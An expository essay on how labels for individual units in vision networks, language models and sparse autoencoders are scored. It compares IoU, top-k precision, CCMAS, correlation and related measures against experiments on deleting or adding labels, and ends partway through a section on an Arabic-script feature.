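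They ran ADE20K, a collection of pictures with outlined objects, through a ResNet18 trained on Places and recorded the activations in its last convolutional layer. They then divided each unit's activations into five consecutive ranges using k-means, an algorithm that groups values so that each is close to the mean of its group. Each range has a mask containing only the positions with activations in that range, so a very strong activation counts as "off" in the mask for a weaker range. The label for a range is the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with its mask.

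With about 1,200 concepts and three ways to join them, there are roughly 15 billion formulas of three concepts. The program therefore uses beam search, which extends only the few best formulas at each length. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula, and compared the two methods on the top 0.5% of activations. Beam search returned a formula other than the best one for 9% of units in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. But for the ResNet18 units where the formulas differed, the best formula raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077. Beam search rarely misses a much better label, but several formulas can fit a unit almost equally well, so the exact wording of a label shouldn't be taken too seriously.

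### What the labels cover

These are the averages that La Rosa and colleagues report for ResNet18. The last column comes from a random sample of 128 units.

| Activations | IoU | Share of mask on the label | Share of labelled area found | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
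| Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.08 | 15% | 18% | – |
| Top 0.5%, one concept (Network Dissection) | 0.05 | 14% | 15% | – |

Even within the range it is meant to describe, Network Dissection's label covers only 14% of the mask on average, and the mask covers only 15% of the area with that label. Precision is similar when counting pictures instead of pixels, as the mask overlaps the labelled concept in only 14% of pictures with at least one position above the threshold. Recall is much higher, because the mask overlaps the concept in 58% of the pictures that show it. This is a harsher test of precision than the top 60 images, since a single position above the threshold is enough for a picture to count, but it shows how much of a unit's behaviour a label can leave out even above the threshold.

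Most labels for the weakest range are meaningless, even though that range has the highest IoU. They are usually combinations of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and the same few recur across units. When the team ran the program on untrained networks, whose activations are essentially random, it returned labels of this kind for every range. The team therefore calls them *default labels*.

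Default labels can score well because large areas overlap by chance. A random mask covering 30% of all pixels and a label covering 50% have an expected overlap of 15%, which gives an IoU of 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. That is close to the 0.27 in the table. The program has to return its best formula even when nothing fits, and it can easily cover many pixels by joining several common colours. IoU scores for different ranges are not comparable unless the masks are about the same size.

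A default label means that the program found nothing more specific than it would find in an untrained network. The activations could still carry information, since they could follow a pattern that ADE20K has no label for. In ResNet18, almost all units get a default label in the weakest range, over a third in the second, and almost none in the upper three. So a large part of what the usual threshold discards matches specific concepts.

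Default labels are associated with activations near zero rather than with low activations in general. The team also tested a layer of DenseNet161 without ReLU, where activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle range. In that layer, 95% of units had a default label in the middle range, compared with 5% in the lowest range and 5% in the highest. Strongly negative activations matched specific concepts about as often as strongly positive ones did, but top-k precision excludes them.

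La Rosa and Gilpin's five-range study shows the same decline. With human annotations, average IoU fell steadily from 0.219 in the weakest range to 0.070 in the strongest.

### Units that change their concept

In some units, the stronger activation ranges have more specific labels than the weaker ones. Unit 455 of the ResNet18, for example, matches streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. A label based on its strongest responses would be too narrow, but not completely wrong. Unit 368 is harder to describe with one label, because its ranges match windmills, closets and amusement parks.

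La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 units and judged that about 15% had related concepts in every range and the other 85% were mixed. Mu and Andreas had found that 31% of units were mixed in the top range alone. Both figures depend on what the researchers considered related, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that theirs is only an indication.

The increase from 31% to 85% is also less dramatic than it looks. A unit with five labels has five chances to include something unrelated. If each range independently had a 31% chance of being mixed, the share of units with no mixed range would be

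$$0.69^5 \approx 0.16$$

and 84% would count as mixed. The ranges of a real unit aren't independent, and a unit also counts as mixed if two ranges disagree with each other. Still, the 85% doesn't show that weaker responses are any more jumbled than the strongest ones.

A top-k label can miss what a unit responds to at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe unit 136 in the last group of layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its highest activations are for snow and skiing, and its lower ones include many for dog-like animals. They used ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. The classes for snowmobiles, skis and dog sleds alone provide 150 pictures, more than enough to fill a top-60 list. A worker who saw only that list could reasonably write "snow" and give the unit a very high score.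 The validation set also has over 5,000 pictures of dogs, from more than 100 breeds, but none of them has to appear in the top 60.

The network may have learned to associate dogs with snow from pictures of dog sleds, but the label "snow detector" would still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to a dog on a lawn.

Weaker responses can also reveal a shortcut the network has learned. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart, using pictures in which squares appeared on the left more often than chance. The six pictures that most activated the output unit for "square" all showed large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. Among six random pictures with activations near zero, three showed other shapes on the left.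 Twelve pictures are very little evidence, but the explanation is plausible. A large, clear square can activate the unit strongly wherever it is, so the effect of position is easier to see when the shape provides less evidence.

### Moving the threshold

If different activation levels match different concepts, a unit's label should depend on the threshold. La Rosa and colleagues tested this on 100 units by widening the range from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Colours became more common among the labels and objects less common, as Zhou and colleagues had found with fewer thresholds.

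Part of this shift comes from the ceiling on IoU. If a mask covers half of all pixels, a concept must cover at least 2% of all pixels to reach an IoU of 0.04, which rules out most objects.

La Rosa and colleagues gave two replies to this objection. The first is that colours and objects have similar average areas but react to the threshold in opposite ways. This isn't convincing if they mean the area within a picture. IoU depends on a concept's area over the whole dataset, and colours appear in far more pictures than objects do in Broden, the source of their annotations.

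The second reply is better. It repeats the analysis from the weakest non-zero activations upwards, using the same fractions. These ranges are as large as the ones at the top but have a different mix of labels. Mask size can't explain that difference, so the activation level must matter too.

### Does the network use the weaker responses?

A weak activation could match a concept without having any effect on the network's output. To test this, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed:

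| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |

They conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions. The numbers support this but don't show that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one. Weak activations are much more common, so the lower ranges almost certainly contain many more positions. The top 0.5% changed as many predictions as all of range 2.

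The changes are also hard to interpret. A changed prediction can be better or worse, and any disturbance will change some predictions that were nearly tied. Masking the weakest range changed 9.7% of predictions, even though 93% of units have only a default label in that range. A comparison with random changes of the same size to the activations would have helped to separate the effect of losing useful information from the effect of any disturbance. La Rosa and colleagues don't specify whether they masked one unit at a time or the whole layer.

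Oikarinen and Weng ran a more precise experiment. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero, one unit at a time, and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 validation pictures. (Loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it also reflects how confident the network is.) They then calculated how much of a unit's total effect came from the pictures that activate it most:

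| Most activating pictures | Share of the unit's total effect | Effect per picture, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 77% | 1.5 times |

The top 60 pictures account for about 1% of a unit's effect, estimated by interpolation. A unit has a much larger effect on these pictures than on an average one, but there are too few of them to make up a large share of the total. The share is somewhat larger in the last group of layers, where the top 100 pictures account for 2%.

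Oikarinen and Weng infer that a faithful label has to describe all of a unit's activations. But their measure may exaggerate the importance of weaker activations, because it adds up the size of every change regardless of its direction. If removing a unit slightly helps the network on half the pictures and slightly hurts it on the others, the measure counts all of these small changes towards the unit's effect, even if they cancel out.

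Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used activation ranges to remove one concept from a language model while keeping others. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on sorting news articles into four topics. For each topic, they zeroed the 30% of units in one layer that it activated most. Accuracy fell by 93 percentage points on that topic and by 66 on the others. When they zeroed these units only while their activation was in the topic's usual range, accuracy on the topic fell just as much, but accuracy on the others fell by only 48 points. Different topics therefore occupy partly different ranges of the same units, but the 48-point loss shows that these ranges still overlap a great deal.

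### Removing selective units

Earlier experiments removed whole units to find out whether selective ones are especially important. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues deleted single units and found that networks with more class-selective units did not generalise better to new pictures, and sometimes did worse. In a follow-up the same year, Zhou and colleagues found that deleting a selective unit reduced accuracy for particular classes. According to the summary in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), gains in other classes often offset this loss, so it did not show in overall accuracy.

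Neither result shows that top-k labels are wrong. If 15 units detect buildings, as in the scene network's pool5, deleting one may do little harm because 14 remain. Zhou and colleagues' result gives the labels some support, since the damage was specific to certain classes. But the damaged class was not always the one the unit was selective for, so a unit's label isn't a reliable guide to what the network will lose without it.

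Selectivity may also matter only in combination with strong activation. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units in each layer of four image networks into 16 equal groups by selectivity for a class and average activation. They then deleted one group at a time and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking. In each network, the most selective and most active group had the largest effect on average. In AlexNet, deleting one such group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Many other selective groups had little effect, which may be why studies that considered selectivity alone found weak results. Top-k precision has the same limitation because it ignores how strongly the pictures activate the unit.

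Deleting a unit shows only how a trained network performs without it. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units at all by adding a penalty for selectivity to the training objective. Their selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation for its preferred class with its mean activation for the other classes.

A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, lost no accuracy when the penalty cut its mean selectivity by a factor of 2.5. A 20-fold cut lowered accuracy by only about 2%. For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity instead made both networks less accurate. The most selective mixtures of units the team could find also became less selective under the penalty, so a shift of selectivity from single units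 to mixtures was not the main explanation for these results.

These networks can do well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn, which is a good reason not to assume that the most selective units explain how a network works. But this doesn't show that ordinary networks make no use of their selective units, or that the penalised networks would have low top-k scores. For example, suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for 60 of the 1,241 monarch photographs and 1 for every other photograph. Its top-60 precision is 100%, but its mean activation for monarchs is only 1.44, so its selectivity index is 0.18, below the average of the Tiny ImageNet network at its most accurate.

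## Measures that count missed images as well as wrong ones

The selectivity index that Leavitt and Morcos penalised is known as *CCMAS*, short for class-conditional mean activation selectivity. If $\mu_A$ is a unit's mean activation for the pictures in class A and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its mean activation for all other pictures, then

$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

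Unlike top-k precision, CCMAS uses every picture in the dataset. But a mean doesn't show how many pictures contributed to it. Gale and colleagues constructed three units to show what can go wrong, using ten classes of 100 pictures each:

| Constructed unit | CCMAS | Top-100 precision | Recall at perfect precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active for one picture of the class, zero for everything else | 1 | 11% | 1% |
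| Active for the whole class, zero for everything else | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Active for everything, but 0.1 higher for the class | 0.06 | 100% | 100% |

The first unit misses 99 of 100 pictures and still gets the maximum score, because any positive number divided by itself is 1. (Its precision is as high as 11% only because 99 of its top 100 places go to pictures tied at zero, about ten of which belong to the class by chance.)

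The third unit separates its class perfectly but scores only 0.06. With a gap of 0.1, that score implies mean activations of about 0.88 for the class and 0.78 for other images. Subtracting 0.78 from every activation would raise the score to 1, even though the next layer could cancel the subtraction by adjusting its biases.

In AlexNet, the mean CCMAS was .49 in conv5, .84 in fc6 and .85 in fc7. The means were almost as high for each unit's second-best class, at .46, .82 and .83. Unit 0 in fc7, for example, scores .813 for maypoles and .808 for chainsaws, so its CCMAS gives little reason to call it a maypole detector.

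### Other ways to score the same lamp unit

Most of the alternatives come from statistics and information retrieval. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision $p$ and recall $r$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

It always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, so the choice between them is a matter of taste.

The *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve is the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the unit more than a random picture without it, counting ties as half. The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall at every threshold. Zhou and colleagues reported the area under this curve, called average precision, for their scene network.

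Finally, *correlation* compares the activations directly with the labels, written as 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others. It needs no threshold. With base rate $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations, it equals

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{b\,(1-b)}$$

The numerator is the same as in CCMAS, but correlation divides it by the spread of the activations, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the correlation.

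The table below gives the scores on these measures for the invented lamp unit from the first section, assuming its activation is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The first two columns use the low and the high threshold on 100,000 pictures, 100 of which show lamps. The last column keeps the low threshold's recall and false-positive rate but assumes that half of the pictures show lamps.

| | On for 90 lamps and 999 others | On for 18 lamps and 2 others | On for 45,000 lamps and 500 others |
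|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8.3% | 90% | 98.9% |
| CCMAS | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ROC area | 0.945 | 0.59 | 0.945 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Correlation | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

CCMAS is nearly perfect in every column, even when the unit misses 82 lamps out of 100. ROC area is much higher at the low threshold, while F1, precision-recall area and correlation are all higher at the high one. So even among measures that count both kinds of error, which threshold scores better depends on how much weight each error gets.

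### Spoiling a correct label

To choose between measures, Oikarinen and colleagues tested them on labels they had deliberately made worse. They started with a unit and its correct label, then deleted half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In a separate test, they doubled the number of labels by labelling random pictures, to imitate one that is too broad. Either change should lower the score.

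Their six-animal example, with a "pets" unit that is on only for the two dogs and the cat, shows why:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Suppose a unit responds to exactly the three pictures labelled "pet". If the label is widened to "animal", which covers all six pictures, precision stays at 1. If it is instead narrowed to "dog" by removing the cat's label, recall stays at 1. Of these measures, only IoU and F1 fall in both cases.

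The team ran both tests on eight sets of units, six from image networks and two from language models. A test counted as passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases. They also ran the tests on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table restates their results in the usual roles, with the unit as the classifier. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units with known concepts.

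| Measure | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k precision | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| ROC area | 52.8% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Precision-recall area | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.69 |
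| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Top-k precision cannot fall when labels are added, because an extra label can only change a top picture from being counted as wrong to being counted as correct. IoU, F1 and correlation passed the test of adding labels. The area under the precision-recall curve passed on real units but failed on simulated ones when half of all pictures showed the concept. In that case, doubling the labels marks nearly every picture as showing the concept, so precision is close to 100% at any threshold. The same measure with the roles of unit and label reversed passed in every case.

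Gale and colleagues recommend signal-detection measures such as informedness, but balanced accuracy, which is informedness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, failed the deletion test.

The difference of means is the numerator of CCMAS. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test CCMAS, but we should expect it to fail for the same reason. Deleting labels at random leaves the mean of the remaining labelled pictures about the same, and the few pictures that lose their label hardly change the mean of the much larger unlabelled group.

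### Why rare concepts are the problem

Suppose a unit is on for exactly the pictures that show a concept, and these are a share $b$ of the dataset. After we delete half of the labels, every picture that still has one turns the unit on, so recall is still 100%. The pictures that lost their labels now count as false positives, but they are a small part of a huge group. The false-positive rate rises from 0 to only

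$$\frac{b/2}{1 - b/2} = \frac{b}{2-b}$$

and ROC area falls by half of that. For a concept in half of the pictures, the drop is about 0.17. For an ImageNet class, with a base rate of 0.1%, it is 0.00025.

Accuracy barely falls in either test when the concept is rare. If $b$ is the fraction of images that show the concept, accuracy falls by $b/2$ when half the labels are deleted and by $b$ when the number of labels is doubled. For an ImageNet class, these drops are 0.0005 and 0.001. They are small because nearly all of the score comes from images that neither show the concept nor activate the unit. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both tests, and correlation falls to about 0.71 if the concept is rare.

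The cut-off of 0.001 is arbitrary and affects some results. When the team lowered it to 0.0001 for the output units of one image network, ROC area fell after deletion for 78% of units instead of 21%. But a rarer concept would make the drop in ROC area even smaller, whereas the drop in IoU for a perfect unit doesn't depend on how rare its concept is.

ROC area and informedness fail the test, but they are still useful for comparing units across datasets because they don't depend on the base rate. For the same reason, they are poor tools for deciding whether a unit's label should be "dog" or "pet".

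### Units with known concepts

The last column of the table comes from a more direct experiment. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose concepts they knew, mostly output units, and used each measure to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate label. A good measure should give the correct pairs higher scores than the incorrect ones. They summarised how well each measure did this as the area under a precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random scores give almost 0.

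Top-k precision averages 0.67, but its score varies widely between settings. For the 1,000 output units of an image network, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as candidate labels, it scored 0.999, the same as IoU. When the team added 400 broader categories to the labels, along with a unit for each, top-k precision fell to 0.08, while IoU scored 0.88 and correlation 0.94. Using a measure that can't penalise broad labels does no harm as long as no candidate label contains another. Labels written by human workers can contain one another, because the workers can write "lamp", "furniture" or "indoor things".

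Correlation probably did best because it uses the activations themselves. Measures such as IoU first use a threshold to reduce them to "on" or "off", and no single threshold suits every unit.

### What a pass leaves open

IoU's good results don't show that Network Dissection's settings are sound. For the units with known concepts, the team chose the activation threshold that worked best on a random 5% of units and then tested the rest, whereas Bau and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5%. The label tests on hidden units did use 0.5%, but those units had no known concepts, so the team took the label with the highest IoU as the correct one. This favours IoU, because it selects labels that overlap with the unit's activity.

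How much deleting labels changes IoU can depend on the threshold. Suppose the threshold gives a unit a mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels, all of them within a concept that covers 5%. IoU is 0.10. If we delete half of the concept's labels at random, IoU falls only to 0.09, because the overlap and the labeled area both shrink by about half. When a mask is much smaller than the concept, IoU is nearly the same as recall, which random deletions don't change on average.

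This may explain IoU's weakest result, which was on the output units of a network trained on Places. Its score fell after deletion for only 56.8% of those units, far below the pass mark, though it cleared that mark on average. The tests also don't show whether the detector cut-off of 0.04 is right, because they check only whether a score falls, not how high it should be.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the two tests is necessary but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity, which is correlation without subtracting the means first, passed both tests and came second on known concepts. But its score on known concepts for one set of units fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation. Most of the units with known concepts are output units, so the ranking of measures might be different for hidden units.

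### The price of counting misses

Recall is important, but crowdsourced studies looked only at the top images, mainly to save money. Top-k precision needs labels for 60 pictures per unit, while recall needs them for the whole dataset. In one such study, Oikarinen and colleagues paid workers $0.06 to check 15 pictures for a concept, or 0.4 cents per picture. At that rate, having one worker check 60 pictures would cost 24 cents, and having three workers check all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures would cost $600 for a single unit and label.

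Even then, the labels would be unreliable. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 pictures show a lizard and workers err at the 13% rate the team measured. A majority vote of three independent workers would be wrong about 4.6% of the time, so it would correctly label about 48 of the lizard pictures and mislabel about 2,300 other pictures as showing lizards.

Using a model to label the pictures can save money. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a network that estimates how well a piece of text fits a picture. However, the model's mistakes then affect the score. In the test with 1,400 labels, replacing the true labels with SigLIP's lowered the result for correlation from 0.94 to 0.70. The evaluation can also become circular if the same model helps write the labels being tested.

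Another way to estimate recall, with little effort, is to generate pictures of the concept with an image generator and compare the unit's response to them with its response to an ordinary dataset. But the ordinary pictures count as negatives even if some of them show the concept, which has the same effect as deleting their labels. Researchers using this method therefore tend to choose measures that deleted labels barely affect, such as ROC area, and these can't identify labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating recall from generated pictures and precision from real ones, then combining them into F1.

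*Top-and-random sampling* takes half of the pictures from the strongest activations and half at random. The random half is supposed to reveal pictures of the concept that the unit misses. With 25 pictures in each half, correlation no longer passed the test with added labels. Its score fell for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% on the full data, and its result on known concepts dropped from 0.88 to 0.66. When a concept is rare, the random half will rarely contain any pictures of it that the unit misses. For a concept in 0.1% of pictures, doubling the labels adds an average of 0.05 labels to a sample of 50, so about 95% of samples don't change.

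Oversampling some pictures is fine if they are given less weight to correct for it. In *importance sampling*, a picture that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts a fiftieth as much. The crowdsourcing study oversampled pictures where both the unit's activation and SigLIP's score were far from their averages, and needed about a thirtieth as many pictures as random sampling for the same error.

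The team also combined the workers' answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, two workers who both see a lizard raise the probability to only 31%. If SigLIP supplies a prior of 50%, the same two answers raise the probability to 98%. This makes better use of few answers, but it gives SigLIP considerable influence over an evaluation that is meant to be human. With 90 pictures and two workers per picture, the evaluation cost 72 cents per unit and label, and the expected error in the correlation was 12% to 16%.

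They used this method to compare five ways of writing labels automatically, on 100 units from each of two image networks. The best was a version of Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations limited to one concept per unit. It uses SigLIP to find its labels, but it also came first when the prior was the same for every picture. Its mean correlations were still only 0.18 and 0.15 with that prior, and 0.21 and 0.24 with SigLIP's. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Noisy answers lower these correlations, and rare concepts limit them, as with the lamp unit's 0.27. Even allowing for this, a single short label evidently leaves out most of what these units do.

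Human evaluation still usually relies on the top images. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, says in a revised version presented in 2026 that existing crowdsourced evaluations are typically limited to the inputs with the highest activations.

### How certain is a score?

Measures that count misses also differ in how many pictures they need. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* derives limits on the difference between a score on a random sample and the score in the whole population. For accuracy on $n$ pictures, the difference is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

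$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the other measures, we replace $n$ with the number of pictures that affect the score. Precision depends only on the pictures that turn the unit on, recall on those that show the concept, and IoU on those that do either. If we compare 1,000 candidate labels, we have to divide $\delta$ by 1,000 so that the limit holds for all of them at once.

Take 50,000 pictures, a concept that appears in 50 of them, and a unit that is on for the top 0.5%, or 250 pictures. With 95% confidence, the limits are:

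| Measure | Pictures that count | Limit for one label | Limit for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | ±0.006 | ±0.010 |
| IoU | 250 to 300 | ±0.08 to 0.09 | ±0.13 to 0.15 |
| Precision | 250 | ±0.09 | ±0.15 |
| Recall | 50 | ±0.19 | ±0.33 |
| ROC area | about 50 | ±0.19 | ±0.33 |

Accuracy has by far the least uncertainty, but it measures almost nothing useful when a concept is rare. The worst-case error limit for IoU is at least twice Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. Typical errors are smaller than these limits. Network Dissection has far more data because it counts pixels instead of pictures, but neighbouring pixels are too similar to count as independent. In the paper's simulations, ROC area and recall were again much less reliable than precision and IoU for a concept with a base rate of 0.1%.

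The same paper proposes giving each unit a set of labels instead of one. The procedure draws 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement and labels the unit on each. It then adds labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Network Dissection's labels for a ResNet-50 were more stable under this procedure than those of CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model to match pictures with text.

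The paper proves a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, assuming this label is among the candidates and beats every other by some margin. A unit that responds to several unrelated things may have no such label. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same pictures. If the original dataset is unrepresentative, every run can return the same wrong label.

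### Selectivity measures and lesions

Even a well-estimated score describes only what activates a unit. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four measures of face selectivity with the effects of *lesions*, which remove parts of the network. The study used a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects, in which removing certain filters is known to harm face recognition in particular.

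One of the four measures was a face selectivity index with a cut-off of 0.3, which is roughly where the response to faces is twice the response to other things. CCMAS would be 0.33 at that point, so the two measures appear to work the same way. The others were $d'$, which divides the difference between two means by the spread of the data, and two significance tests.

The measures gave different estimates of how common face selectivity is. The index classified up to 20% of single positions in the activation maps as face-selective, while the other three measures classified at most 3%. For whole filters, $d'$ gave the highest estimate, at up to 35%.

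None of the four measures predicted the lesion results well. The index came closest, with a rank correlation of −0.29 in the last convolutional layer. (The minus sign probably reflects a ranking in which 1 is the most important filter.) The other three measures gave rankings that were similar to one another but different from the ranking based on lesions.

Yet when Lado and Dobs used each of four measures to choose 96 filters and trained a simple classifier on each set's activations to distinguish 100 people, all four sets did about equally well. Comparing these sets with 96 random filters would show whether selectivity helped at all, or whether information about identity is so widespread in the layer that almost any 96 filters would do.

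## The same problem in language models and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its units has an activation for every token. Researchers label these units from the passages that activate them most, much as the workers in Zhou and colleagues' study labelled image units from photographs. The passages come from collections of millions or billions of tokens, so the top 20 are an even smaller share of the data than the 60 photographs were.

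Much of this work has moved from a model's own neurons to the features of *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, using only a few directions for each token. Each direction is a *feature* and its weight is the feature's activation, so a feature is also a unit in the sense used here.

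Researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper warns that many such neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at the examples that activate them most. One of the team therefore rated how interpretable neurons and features were from examples at 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, without knowing which was which. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A rating above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater couldn't even guess what the neuron represented.

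### One neuron, three themes

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that most activated it suggested a different, convincing label in each of three text collections. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In online novels, they showed characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

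The team then had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that activated a neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. This average is rough because the 25 sets for neurons were spread unevenly over the collections, so at most five neurons can have ratings in all four.

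Random mixtures of neurons did just as well, with patterns in 82% of their sets. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported a similar result for image networks, but it is less surprising here. The outputs that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied can be negative, so they have not passed through ReLU, the step that gives single units a special role in AlexNet.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and so to share a theme, even if the direction has no meaning elsewhere.

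Some neurons do track something more general. The team split each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. About 1.6% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady change in the same direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. But the words most often involved were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which a worker looking at ten sentences about songs would be unlikely to choose as the label.

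### Testing GPT-4's descriptions for both kinds of error

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, five from among those that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

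Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. To find misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each in a sentence. To find wrong activations, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones.

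The neurons' recall was 64% and their precision 50%. (Huang and colleagues swap the two terms.) F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" but missed "Thursday" in one sentence. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These are poor results for the best-scoring descriptions out of 300,000, although the test was strict in counting any activation above zero. But if the 50% includes the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote to fit the descriptions, precision on ordinary text would be lower.

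A small calculation by Huang and colleagues shows how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If a share $n$ of all texts contain it, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If "2001" appears in one text in 1,000, the description's error would go undetected 99.5% of the time, even though the description is wrong about half of what it covers. The random half of a top-and-random sample rarely helps with rare concepts, as the previous section showed for images.

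Huang and colleagues also replaced neurons' activations with the values they had on a different input. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is", inserted the values from "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the model now answered 2001. Replacing the activations of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 scores changed the answers about as often as doing so for random neurons, except on tasks with numbers. So even an accurate description of what activates a neuron may be no guide to what the neuron does.

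### Precision at different levels of activation

Bricken and colleagues measured how one feature's precision depends on its activation. They chose a feature for Arabic script because a program can recognise Arabic characters, so they needed no human or model to label the text. Only 0.13% of the tokens in their data were in Arabic script. The last column below follows from their figures and the odds formula given earlier:

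| Activation of the feature | Tokens in Arabic script | How much likelier an Arabic token is to have this activation than another token |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above zero | 25% | about 260 times |
| Anything above zero | 81% | about 3,300 times |
| Above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 times |

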